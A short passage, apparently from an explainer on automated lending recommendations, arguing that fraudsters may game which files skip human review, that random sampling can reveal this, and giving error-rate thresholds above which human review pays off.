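The share of wrong recommendations on routine files may rise over time, because brokers or fraudsters who learn which applications skip human review have a reason to make bad ones look similar. The random sample can reveal this. With the rates above and equal costs for both kinds of error, human review starts to reduce errors when more than 3.2% of the recommendations on routine files are wrong. For the lender, whose defaults cost nine times as much as wrong refusals, review is worthwhile above about 0.4%, before counting the reviewers' pay.
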